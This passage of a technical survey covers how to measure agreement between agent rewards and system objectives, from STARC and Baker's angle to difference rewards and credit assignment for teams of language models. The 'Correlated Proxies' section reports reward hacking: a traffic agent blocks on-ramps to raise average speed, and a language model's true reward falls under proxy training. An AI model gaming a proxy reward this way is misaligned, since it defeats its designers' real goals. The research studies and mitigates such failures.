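*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between rewards for a particular environment. These distances also ignore how reward is divided among the states an action can lead to, as long as the average is the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, getting 1 in both states is equivalent to getting 2 in one and nothing in the other. Two rewards have a STARC distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

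Up to constant factors, a small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case regret, and a large distance guarantees that some choice between policies leads to large regret. Regret here is measured as a share of the gap in reward between the best and worst policies. EPIC gives neither guarantee, in part because $\lVert R\rVert_2$ can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same reward. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can give a lower bound on regret for every environment, since actions have no effect in some environments. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment in advance.

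To test the distances, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with actual regret, and a comparable STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856. The choice of norm, the formula for the size of a reward function, mattered even more. One variant of EPIC with different norms had a correlation of 0.052. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, their STARC metric put four alternative rewards in the expected order, but it estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two rewards whose true distance is zero.

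All these guarantees assume that one decision maker controls everything. If a single controller chose all four contributions in the public goods game to maximise the first agent's payoff, it would keep that agent's unit and contribute the other three. Welfare would be 7, a quarter of the way down from the best result of 8 to the worst result of 4. When four separate agents each maximise their own payoff, welfare is 4, although the distance between each agent's payoff and welfare is 0.5 in both cases. Skalse and colleagues leave the multi-agent setting to future work.

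### Baker's angle

Economists arrived at a similar measure by asking how a firm should reward an employee whose contribution it cannot measure properly. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Distortion depends on the angle between what the measure rewards and what the firm values.

*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) models an employee who divides effort between several tasks, with effort $a_i$ on task $i$. The value to the firm is $\sum d_i a_i$, the performance measure is $\sum y_i a_i$ plus random noise, and the effort costs the employee $\tfrac12\sum a_i^2$. If the firm pays a bonus of $s$ per unit of measured performance, the employee chooses $a_i = s\,y_i$, whereas the best choice for the firm and employee together is $a_i = d_i$. A larger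 bonus makes the employee work harder but doesn't change the proportion of effort spent on each task, which depends only on the weights $y_i$.

If the employee doesn't mind risk and the firm sets the best possible bonus, the share of the maximum surplus that they achieve is

$$\cos^2\beta = \frac{\left(\sum d_i y_i\right)^2}{\sum d_i^2\,\sum y_i^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the angle between the two lists of weights. Suppose the firm values quantity and quality equally but measures only quantity. The angle is 45 degrees, and the firm and employee achieve half the possible surplus. If the measure also counts quality, at half the weight of quantity, they achieve 90 percent. Noise reduces the surplus further when the employee dislikes risk.

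The correlation between two objectives is the cosine of the angle between their lists of payoffs, after subtracting each list's average. In the public goods game, welfare has weights of (1, 1, 1, 1) on the four contributions, and the first agent's payoff has weights of (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The cosine is 0.5 and the angle is 60 degrees. But unlike Baker's employee, who carries out every task, an agent in this game controls only its own contribution, and the two weights on that contribution have opposite signs.

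The squared cosine is also the same whether the measure and the firm's value move in the same direction or in opposite directions. A firm can use a measure that always moves against value by rewarding reductions in it, but nobody can reverse an agent's own objective in this way.

Budde objects that the angle predicts the surplus only if the tasks are independent and equally hard. In his example, the firm values only the first of two tasks, while the measure counts both equally, so the formula predicts half the possible surplus. But if work on either task makes the other easier, the ideal plan includes some work on the second task too, and the measure achieves three quarters of the possible surplus. Budde concludes that agreement between the measure and the firm's objective matters only to the extent that it brings the employee's actual efforts closer to the best ones.

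### Sensitivity to the choice of outcomes

A payoff correlation can take almost any value if someone is free to choose the outcomes. The following scores all come from the public goods game with four agents and a multiplier of 2:

| Which contributions vary | Correlation of one agent's payoff with welfare |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's own | −1 |
| Only those of the other three agents | 1 |
| All four, with everyone making the same choice | 1 |
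| All four, independently and half of the time | 0.5 |
| The agent's own half of the time, each of the others' one time in twenty | −0.27 |

Restricting the sample to what the agents actually do may not help. If they have settled into contributing nothing, neither objective varies and the correlation is undefined.

In *The Axiom of Consent*, Farzulla (2026) reports the same sensitivity in experiments on learning agents that allocate resources, each with its own target. Targets intended to put agents in opposition may not produce negatively correlated objectives over the states the agents can reach. More closely correlated targets reduced the reward gap, the measure of poor coordination, when agents competed over a shared state, but made no difference to independent learners with separate tasks. Farzulla therefore treats the correlation between targets as a narrow proxy, not a general measure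 of alignment.

Outcomes that no sensible agent would choose can dominate the score. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma gain a third action, sabotage. If either uses it, each player gets −10, or −11 if that player sabotaged. Sabotage is always worse than the other two actions, and mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. But five of the nine joint actions are now disastrous for both players, which raises the correlation between their payoffs from −0.69 to 0.93.

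An older measure, the political scientist Robert Axelrod's index of conflict of interest, is the share of the players' joint demands that they cannot satisfy together. It has a related weakness, which is that payoffs that occur in no equilibrium can change it. In an example from *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria* (Hausken, 2007), one equilibrium gives the players 4 and 3, another gives them 3 and 4, and they get 1 and 2 if neither gives way. The index is 1/6. If extra actions make payoffs of 6 for one player and 5 for the other possible, the index rises to 2/3, even though neither payoff occurs in an equilibrium. Hausken argues that these payoffs are irrelevant because neither player could get the other to accept them.

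Correlation is also symmetric, so it gives a pair of agents one number even if their positions are quite different. Suppose agent A can give up 1 to provide 3 to agent B, and B can take an action that earns 1 for each of them. If they choose independently at random, the correlation between their payoffs is −0.45. But if each acts in its own interest, B takes the action that also benefits A, and A does not help B.

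### Correlations that break under optimisation

The ordinary behaviour of an existing system is a natural choice of outcomes, since designers usually have it in mind when they write a reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds on this idea. It calls a proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for the true one, $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that a "base policy" visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

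In the traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true objective is to minimise total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving the two agree, because traffic moves faster when commutes are short. An agent trained on speed alone learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so that cars already on the motorway drove fast while those on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never park on a ramp, so the original data contained hardly any cases where average speed was high but total commuting time was long.

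Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in a small grid world, and in a language model trained on a reward learned from preference data. The table gives the median true reward in four of these, where higher is better:

| | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on proxy, kept close to base policy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
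| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

To keep an agent close to the base policy, they subtract a penalty based on the following bound:

$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

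The gains are relative to the base policy, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they visit. If the new policy spends all its time in situations that took up half of the base policy's time, $\chi^2$ is 1. With a correlation of 0.9, the proxy must rise by at least 0.44 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement. If those situations took up 1 percent of the base policy's time, $\chi^2$ is 99 and the proxy must rise by 4.3 standard deviations. A high correlation under the base policy therefore offers little protection once an agent's behaviour moves far from that policy.

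Keeping each of the agent's actions similar to the base policy's is not always enough. In the insulin simulation, slightly smaller doses at each step eventually pushed glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences between the situations the agent reaches and those the base policy reaches.

Laidlaw and colleagues' method still trains the agent against one fixed proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the agent to do well under the worst proxy that has the given correlation. In their experiments, this consistently gave better worst-case returns than the earlier method.

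Very little disagreement between two objectives can cause complete failure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct an environment with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, which earns nothing. From there it can move to a stepping stone, which earns −1 per step, and then to a goal, which earns a large reward and returns the agent to the common state. The agent can also stay on the stepping stone indefinitely.

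Suppose the goal is worth 20 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. Suppose also that the designer, knowing the stepping stone is useful, gives it a reward of 1 instead of −1. The designer's reward and the true reward have a correlation of more than 0.99 across the three states. Under the designer's reward, a full trip to the goal and back earns 21 in about 102 steps, or roughly 0.2 per step. Staying on the stepping stone earns 1 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible average.

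Programs that learn from human choices can easily make this mistake, because people often choose things for their consequences. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. The paper's proof covers only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures where an agent can rarely return to states with high reward but can linger in states that are useful only as a means to reward.

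Free-riding in the public goods game has a different cause, because the agents' objectives contain no error for optimisation to exploit. When nobody contributes, welfare and each agent's payoff are both below their averages, as expected if the two are positively correlated.

### Splitting a game into common interest and conflict

Instead of summarising the whole game in one number, one can divide the payoffs into a part that the players share and a part over which they compete. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, credit Kalai and Kalai with the result that every game splits in exactly one way into a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. With two players, the common part is the average of their payoffs, and the zero-sum part is what each receives above or below that average. The prisoner's dilemma splits as follows:

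| Joint action (row, column) | Payoffs | Common part, to each | Zero-sum part (row, column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |

In the common part, cooperating is better by 0.5 if the other player cooperates and by 1.5 if the other defects. In the zero-sum part, defecting is better by 2.5 in both cases. The net gains from defection are therefore 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 and 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, the same as in the original game.

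The split also explains the correlation of −0.69. The common part accounts for about 15 percent of the variance in a player's payoff and the zero-sum part for about 85 percent. When both players' payoffs have the same variance, as they do here, the correlation is the common part's share minus the zero-sum part's share.

### Payoffs that do not affect incentives

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) separates out a "nonstrategic" component of a game, made up of the payoffs to each agent that depend only on what the other agents do. An agent cannot change these payoffs, so they have no effect on its best response or on the equilibria of the game. This gives reason to doubt that the players defect because conflict makes up 85 percent of the game.

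In the prisoner's dilemma, this component is the average of a player's two possible payoffs given the other player's action, which is 4 if the other cooperates and 0.5 if the other defects. It accounts for 83 percent of the variance in a player's payoff. The remainder is a gain or loss of 1 when the other player cooperates and of 0.5 when the other defects. The correlation between the two players' remainders is 0.1. Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from the part of the payoffs that does not affect either player's decision.

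One can also replace the nonstrategic payoffs with others. Suppose both players get 0 if they both cooperate, 2 each if exactly one defects, and 3 each if both defect. A player still gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But the two players now always receive the same payoff, so the correlation between their payoffs is 1, and mutual defection is the best result for both.

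The public goods game allows the same exercise. In every row of the next table, an agent that contributes loses 0.5, so nobody contributes. The rows differ only in what a contribution does to each of the other three agents:

| Effect of a contribution on each other agent | Effect on welfare | Correlation of one agent's payoff with welfare | Welfare when nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | +4 | 0.76 | Lowest possible |
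| +0.5 (the original game) | +1 | 0.5 | Lowest possible |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Highest possible |
| −0.5 | −2 | 1 | Highest possible |

A correlation of 0.5 between the two objectives can occur with either the worst or the best result. The correlation is also higher when a contribution helps each of the other agents by 1.5 than when it helps each by 0.5, even though free-riding does four times as much damage in the first case.

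Candogan and colleagues divide the rest of a game into a potential component and a harmonic one. In a potential game, whenever an agent changes its own action, a single function changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. Agents that each improve their own payoff therefore act as if this function were their shared objective. In harmonic games, such as matching pennies, agents can keep improving their own payoffs one after another in an endless cycle, and there is generally no equilibrium unless agents randomise. If every payoff in a game is within 0.1 of the corresponding payoff in some potential game, then at any equilibrium of that potential game, no agent in the original game can gain more than 0.2 by changing its action.

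The public goods game is a potential game. Its potential is $-0.5\,(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4)$, while welfare is $4 + (c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4)$. The potential therefore has a correlation of −1 with welfare, whereas each agent's payoff has a correlation of 0.5 with it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the potential can be the shared payoff of 0, 2 or 3 from the modified game, and its correlation with the sum of the original payoffs is −0.84. The potential is a better guide than the individual payoffs to how self-interested agents will affect welfare, because it changes only with the gains that agents can obtain through their own actions.

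Nonstrategic payoffs do not affect a game's equilibria, but they do affect how good those equilibria are. Candogan and colleagues show that changing these payoffs can make the equilibria coincide with the game's efficient outcomes. They should therefore be kept in the system objective but left out of a measure of an agent's incentives. The degree of factoredness maintains this separation by comparing how an agent's own change affects its payoff with how the same change affects the system objective.

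## Whether an agent's own actions help the system

The idea of judging an agent's objective only by changes in that agent's own behaviour comes from the research programme of Wolpert and Tumer on private and world utilities. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, gave a precise condition. Let $z$ be the state of the whole system, including every agent's action, $g_i$ the objective of agent $i$, and $G$ the system objective. The system is factored if, for every agent $i$ and every pair of states $z$ and $z'$ that differ only in agent $i$'s part,

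$$g_i(z) \ge g_i(z') \iff G(z) \ge G(z').$$

In a factored system, an agent that improves its own result by changing its own behaviour also improves the system's result.

They contrast this with a requirement that sounds just as reasonable, that any change that benefits all the agents at once must also raise the world utility. Every system whose objective is the sum of the agents' payoffs meets that requirement, including the public goods game, where everyone would benefit from a move to full contribution but no agent can make that move alone.

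### The degree of factoredness

The 1999 condition either holds or fails. Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, turned it into a score, and they presented the method again in a journal article, *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2008). The degree of factoredness of $g_i$ at a state $z$ is

$$F_{g_i}(z) = \frac{\sum_{z'} u\big[(g_i(z) - g_i(z'))\,(G(z) - G(z'))\big]}{\sum_{z'} 1},$$

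where $z'$ runs over the states that differ from $z$ only in agent $i$'s part, and $u[x]$ is 1 if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The product in the brackets is positive when both objectives rise or both fall. The score is therefore the share of the agent's own possible changes that move the two objectives in the same direction.

To estimate how far an agent's objective agrees with the system's, Agogino and Tumer let the agents act at random and record the states they pass through. At each recorded state, they change only one agent's part and compare both objectives before and after. This requires no learning, so designers can reject a bad reward before training. Agogino and Tumer average the scores separately for different kinds of state, because a reward can agree with the system objective in some situations and oppose it in others. Trained agents may visit different states from agents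 acting at random, but this made little difference in a preliminary check.

As written, the formula counts a change as a disagreement if it leaves the system objective $G$ unchanged. A rover in empty terrain can often move without affecting $G$, so even a reward equal to $G$ would score below 1. Excluding such changes from the count solves this.

The restriction to changes in one agent's action matters more. *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2022) contains a formula that compares every joint move with every other. Under this formula, an agent's selfish payoff in the public goods game scores 0.45, mostly because of pairs in which the other three agents behave differently. A reward of 1 for contributing and 0 for keeping, which would make every agent contribute, scores only 0.33. Leaving out ties ranks the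 two correctly, but the scores are still close, at 0.74 for the selfish payoff and 0.86 for the contribution reward. When only one agent's action changes, the selfish payoff scores 0 and the contribution reward scores 1.

### Learnability

Giving every agent the system objective as its reward makes a system factored at once. The drawback is that an agent may be unable to tell which of its actions helped, as with the lazy agents described earlier. Learnability measures how strongly a reward responds to the agent's own behaviour compared with everyone else's. For two states $z$ and $z'$, Agogino and Tumer define it as

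$$L(g_i, z, z') = \frac{\lvert g_i(z) - g_i(z_i', z_{-i})\rvert}{\lvert g_i(z) - g_i(z_i, z_{-i}')\rvert},$$

and then average over $z'$. Here $z_i$ is agent $i$'s part of the state and $z_{-i}$ is the rest. The numerator replaces what the agent does and the denominator replaces what all the others do. Kim and colleagues average the numerator and the denominator separately, which avoids dividing by zero when the others' changes happen to cancel out.

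By that version, if all four agents in the public goods game contribute half the time, the learnability of welfare is 2/3 when one or two of the other three agents contribute, and 1/3 when none or all of them do. With 100 agents, of whom about half contribute, it falls to about 0.13. The selfish payoff has the same learnability as welfare, because an agent's own contribution and another agent's contribution change its payoff by the same amount (0.5) and change welfare by the same amount (1). Learnability ignores the direction of these changes, so an agent with a learnable but badly aligned reward finds the harmful behaviour sooner.

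### Team, local and difference rewards

Agogino and Tumer compare three ways of deriving an agent's reward from the system objective:

$$T_i = G(z), \qquad P_i = G(z_i), \qquad D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}).$$

$T_i$ is the team reward, the same for every agent. Its degree of factoredness is 1, but its learnability falls as the team grows. Some current systems still use it, including *s³* (2026), a method for training groups of language-model agents. If at least one agent reaches the correct answer, the team receives a reward between 0.75 and 1, depending on how much text it generated. Otherwise it receives 0. *s³* doesn't use a sum over agents, because that would make a larger team worth more just for its size, or an average, because that would encourage each agent to solve the problem separately.

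$P_i$ is the local reward, the system objective computed as if agent $i$ were alone. Other agents' actions can't affect it, so its learnability is unlimited. But it is not guaranteed to be factored, because an agent can earn a high local reward by duplicating work another agent has already done.

$D_i$ is the difference reward, the system objective minus what it would have been without the agent, or with the agent's action replaced by a default. The difference reward is fully factored. To see why, take two states $z$ and $z'$ that differ only in agent $i$'s part. Then $z_{-i}$ is the same in both, so the subtracted terms cancel:

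$$D_i(z) - D_i(z') = G(z) - G(z').$$

With difference rewards, whenever agent $i$ changes its own behaviour, its reward changes by exactly as much as the system objective $G$. In Candogan and colleagues' terms, this makes the task a potential game with potential $G$. The term subtracted from $G$ is a nonstrategic payoff, which doesn't affect the agent's incentives but contains much of the variation that other agents cause.

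Holmstrom's impossibility result does not apply here, even though each agent receives credit for everything its effort adds. The result is about teams that must divide a real output among their members, and training rewards do not have to add up to any particular total.

### "Wonderful life" and "aristocrat" utilities

Wolpert and colleagues called the difference reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never existed. They compute it by "clamping" the agent's part of the state to a fixed value. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari note that the result is factored for any choice of fixed value.

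The choice of what to substitute for an agent's action can still affect how fast agents learn. In one test, simulated people chose music formats, and each was happier when friends chose the same ones. Replacing the agent's choice with "no format at all" gives the agent's marginal contribution, which is essentially what economists' Groves mechanism pays. Replacing it with "all formats" worked more than 100 times better.

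The "aristocrat utility" subtracts an average instead of a single alternative:

$$AU_i = G(z) - \mathbb{E}_{z_i'}\big[G(z_i', z_{-i})\big],$$

where the expectation is over the moves the agent might have made. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* explains the name as a loose reference to the comparison between the agent's actual action and its average one. Under mild approximations, this choice of subtracted term gives the highest learnability that any difference reward can have. The paper adds that a system can't in general be factored and also have unlimited learnability for every agent. The wonderful life utility is usually less learnable than the aristocrat utility, but it avoids the expectation, which can be hard to compute.

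When actions have later consequences, the designer must also decide how much of the state to reset. Suppose one agent in the public goods game moves first, two of the others then do the opposite of what it did, and the fourth never contributes. Welfare is 5 if the first mover contributes and 6 if it keeps its unit. A difference reward that resets only the first mover's own contribution gives it 5 − 4 = 1 for contributing and 6 − 6 = 0 for keeping, so the worse choice earns more. Resetting the two followers as well gives it 5 − 4 = 1 for contributing and 6 − 4 = 2 for keeping.

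Wolpert and colleagues prove their result for a reward that clamps everything the agent influences to fixed values. Computing this reward requires knowing what the agent influenced, but not simulating how events would have unfolded without the agent, because the clamped state need not be one that could ever occur.

### Equal correlation, opposite behaviour

In the public goods game, let the default action be to contribute nothing. The difference reward is then

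$$D_i = \Big(4 + \sum_j c_j\Big) - \Big(4 + \sum_{j \ne i} c_j\Big) = c_i.$$

The agent gets 1 if it contributes and 0 if it does not. The aristocrat utility is $c_i$ minus the agent's own probability of contributing, which gives the same incentive. The following table compares the difference reward with the selfish payoff, with the team reward, and with a reward for the units an agent keeps, assuming independent contributions half of the time:

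| Agent's reward | Correlation with welfare | Degree of factoredness | Learnability | Contributors in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish payoff | 0.5 | 0 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Team reward | 1 | 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 4 |
| Difference reward | 0.5 | 1 | Unlimited | 4 |
| Units kept | −0.5 | 0 | Unlimited | 0 |

The selfish payoff and the difference reward have the same standard deviation, and the same correlation and covariance (0.25) with welfare. All of the difference reward's covariance comes from the agent's own contribution, whereas the selfish payoff's combines −0.125 from the agent's own contribution with +0.375 from the other three agents' contributions. An agent that maximises its selfish payoff acts on the negative part because it controls only its own contribution. Welfare ends at 4 with the selfish payoff and at 8 with the difference reward.

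The degree of factoredness separates these two rewards completely, but the correlation does not. The team reward leads to the same equilibrium as the difference reward, and its perfect correlation adds only noise from the other agents.

The local reward is not in the table because in this game it differs from the difference reward only by a constant. A lone agent whose contribution doubled would end with $1 + c_i$. Contributions to the pot add up, so no agent's effort makes another's redundant. When efforts do overlap, the two rewards differ by more than a constant.

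### The bar problem and the rovers

An early test used a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to go to a bar when it is lively but not packed. Wolpert and colleagues simulated 168 agents who each picked one of seven nights every week. A night with $x$ visitors was worth $x e^{-x/6}$ to the system, a value that peaks at six visitors. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh.

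If each night's value is divided equally among its visitors, the shares add up exactly to the system objective, as payoffs do in the public goods game. But each visitor on a night with $x$ visitors gets $e^{-x/6}$, and so prefers the emptiest night. The agents therefore spread out evenly, at about 24 a night, which overcrowds every night. After 2,000 weeks, a typical run earned 3.25 a week, compared with 13.05 for agents with difference rewards. Under the difference reward, a seventh visitor to a good night loses slightly, while one more visitor to the packed night changes almost nothing, so the extra agents stay on the packed night, where they do the least harm.

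Agents with the team reward had reached only 6.01 by then. They eventually found the best arrangement, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with difference rewards. Both rewards are factored, but Wolpert and colleagues estimated that the difference reward was about 11 times more learnable. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari found a similar result in bin packing. With 20 items, agents using the wonderful life utility needed an average of 3.3 bins after 200 steps, compared with 7.8 for agents using the team reward.

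Agogino and Tumer tested their measures on a harder problem, in which 30 simulated rovers explore a plane containing points of interest. Each point has a value, and an observation is worth that value divided by the squared distance between the rover and the point, with a minimum distance of 5 units. The system objective counts only the closest rover's observation of each point. Each rover senses nearby points and other rovers through eight inputs, which a small neural network turns into a movement. The movements carry 10 percent random noise, and an episode lasts 15 steps.

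In the static world, 15 points worth 3 each lie on one side and one point worth 10 lies on the other. Suppose a rover leaves a point worth 3, which it alone was observing from 5 units away, and joins another rover that is already 5 units from the point worth 10. Ignoring distant observations, its local reward rises from 0.12 to 0.40, but the system loses 0.12 and the rover's difference reward falls from 0.12 to zero. In the changing world, 100 points of equal value appear in new random positions in every episode, so the rovers must learn a general way of responding to what they sense.

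The difference reward requires each rover to know where all the others are, so the experiment also included a partly informed version that used about 3 percent of the location data. Sampling before any training showed the strengths and weaknesses of all four rewards. In many states, the local reward agreed with the system objective less often than it would by chance. The team reward had low learnability except near points of interest. The partly informed difference reward agreed with the system objective much more often than the local reward did, and it was more learnable than the full difference reward.

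Training confirmed much of this. In the changing world, rovers with local rewards did worse than random. The partly informed difference reward beat the full one in the static world but not in the changing world, so its higher learnability did not always make up for its lower factoredness. Neither measure alone would have picked the best reward in both worlds, and the method has no fixed rule for trading one off against the other. The method's advantage is that its measurements took 50 trials in the changing world, whereas choosing a reward by full simulation took 6,000, a saving that Agogino and Tumer report as two orders of magnitude.

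Measuring incentives before training has since helped automated reward design too. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), a language model wrote rewards for pairs of agents. When it also received explicit measurements of the incentives, its rewards led to the highest return in all three tasks, although each search ran only once per condition. In a cooking task, giving intermediate rewards only to the acting chef, instead of to both chefs, cut the return from about 65 to 0.4.

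### Difference rewards for teams of language models

A team of language models typically receives one score for its final answer, which is a team reward with the usual problems. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the difference reward almost unchanged to a pair of models: a "Thinker", which writes out reasoning, and a "Solver", which reads it and answers. The Thinker's contribution is the pair's score minus the score the Solver gets when it answers alone. The Thinker therefore gets no credit if the Solver would have been right anyway.

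The gains over a shared reward were small on MATH500, ranging from 1 to 2.2 percentage points across four base models. On AMC23, a small test on which scores change in steps of 2.5 points, three models improved by 10 to 15 points and one fell by 12.5. With a different training algorithm, one model did worse on MATH500 under the new method than under the shared reward. The new method also used more computation, which favoured it somewhat in the comparison. The comparison covers only half of the team, because removing the Solver leaves no answer to score.

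Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to removal in *The Trace Is the State*. An agent that normally reads a colleague's message behaves differently when the message is missing, so removal measures the value of having the colleague at all rather than the value of the particular message. This shifts the credit of every message at a given point by the same amount, which preserves their ranking but distorts comparisons between agents.

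Their method, C3, instead replaces the message with others that the same agent might have written. It then runs the rest of the team to the end several times and compares the average scores. This is close to a sampled aristocrat utility. Agents that communicate only through recorded text can restart from any point in the record, which may be impossible in a physical environment. With four reruns per message, C3's ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 reruns, while two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. A network trained to predict the scores from the same data had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference. A two-agent team trained on C3's credit scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500 than the stronger of two baselines.

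### Routers, and what lower noise is worth

In other systems several models propose answers, a router picks one, and only that answer earns a reward. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, consider a router that picks agent 1's answer 80 percent of the time and agent 2's otherwise. A correct answer earns 1. Agent 1's contribution is the fall in the expected reward if the router could pick only agent 2:

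| Who is correct | Average shared reward | Agent 1's pay if only the selected agent earns | Agent 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

Rewarding only the agent that the router selects gives each agent a reason to get selected even when another agent's answer is just as good. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that an agent trained this way increases its own expected reward from being selected, and that the resulting bias equals the reward it takes from its competitors. The agents therefore have a competitive objective, although the designer built the team to cooperate.

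They also prove that subtracting from the reward any term that doesn't depend on the agent's own output leaves the average training update unchanged. The policy gradient, the direction in which training adjusts an agent to increase its expected reward, is therefore the same on average for the team reward and the difference reward, so a difference reward can help only by reducing noise. This result restates learnability for modern training methods and implies that the benefit should grow with team size.

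The experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fit that prediction. For one of the agent roles, the noise of an estimated difference reward was 41 percent of the shared reward's noise with three agents, 15 percent with six and 9 percent with nine. In training with three agents, no reward had a clear advantage. With nine agents, Ben-Gal and Tong gave identical copies of an agent different rewards within the same team, so that chance affected them all equally. The copy with the difference reward learned more than the copy with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At twice the shared reward's best learning rate, 4 of 10 copies with the shared reward collapsed, while none with the difference reward did.

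The nine-agent test used a router that picked agents at random, which removes the bias of rewarding only the selected agent. The difference reward also did better than that scheme, in 21 of 30 comparisons, but this could be chance. Estimating the reward can also cancel the benefit. When a trained router rarely picks some agents, their answers are seldom scored, and one estimator that corrected for this was 15 times noisier than the shared reward.

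### Agents that act in sequence

When agents take turns, an early agent affects the result both directly and through what later agents do with its work. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, extend the aristocrat utility to this case. An agent's credit is the expected team reward given everything up to and including its action, minus the expected reward given only what came before:

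$$A_k = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1, \ldots, a_k] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{k-1}].$$

Both expectations include the responses of later agents, so the credit covers the followers that a simple reset would miss.

COSAC estimates these expectations without further calls to the environment. It fits a simple model that splits the team reward into one term per agent, then uses that model to score imaginary continuations generated by the current agents. When scoring takes a lot of resources, this method uses fewer than C3's reruns, but it depends on the fitted model being roughly accurate. In a test game with known rewards and 16 agents, COSAC's credit had 30 times less squared error than the shared reward. With two agents, the shared reward led to slightly better learning, and COSAC's advantage appeared only in larger teams.

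Deshmukh and colleagues also trained four small language models to answer science questions in turn, rewarding them for reaching a correct consensus. Training regret, the average shortfall from the maximum reward during training, was 17 percent lower with their method than with the best competing method. In a four-stage Python coding team, it was 61 percent lower than with the shared reward. But one task out of ten produced 81 percent of the coding gain, the difference was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.051), and both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs.

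An additive model fails when the reward depends on combinations of actions. In a game where two agents earned 1 if their choices were both odd or both even, and lost 1 otherwise, agents trained using COSAC with one term per agent learned more slowly than agents trained on the shared reward. Adding a term for every pair of actions made learning faster. The number of such terms grows quickly with the size of the groups that interact.

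### When nobody can compute the counterfactual

Every difference reward depends on an estimate of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, tested how much the quality of that estimate matters. Eight simulated agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a fire that spreads randomly over a grid. The simulator can return to any moment and replay it with the same random events, so it can compute exactly how much burning an agent's action prevented in that step.

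Lower scores mean less burning. Agents with these exact difference rewards scored 20.9 percent, compared with 24.7 percent for agents with a local reward for treating cells in or next to the fire, and 26.6 percent for agents with the shared reward. Agents with the exact rewards did better than each of the others in all eight matched pairs of runs. A fourth group learned from a critic, a network that estimates the counterfactual by predicting the team's return for each possible action. That group scored 27.0 percent, no better than agents with the shared reward.

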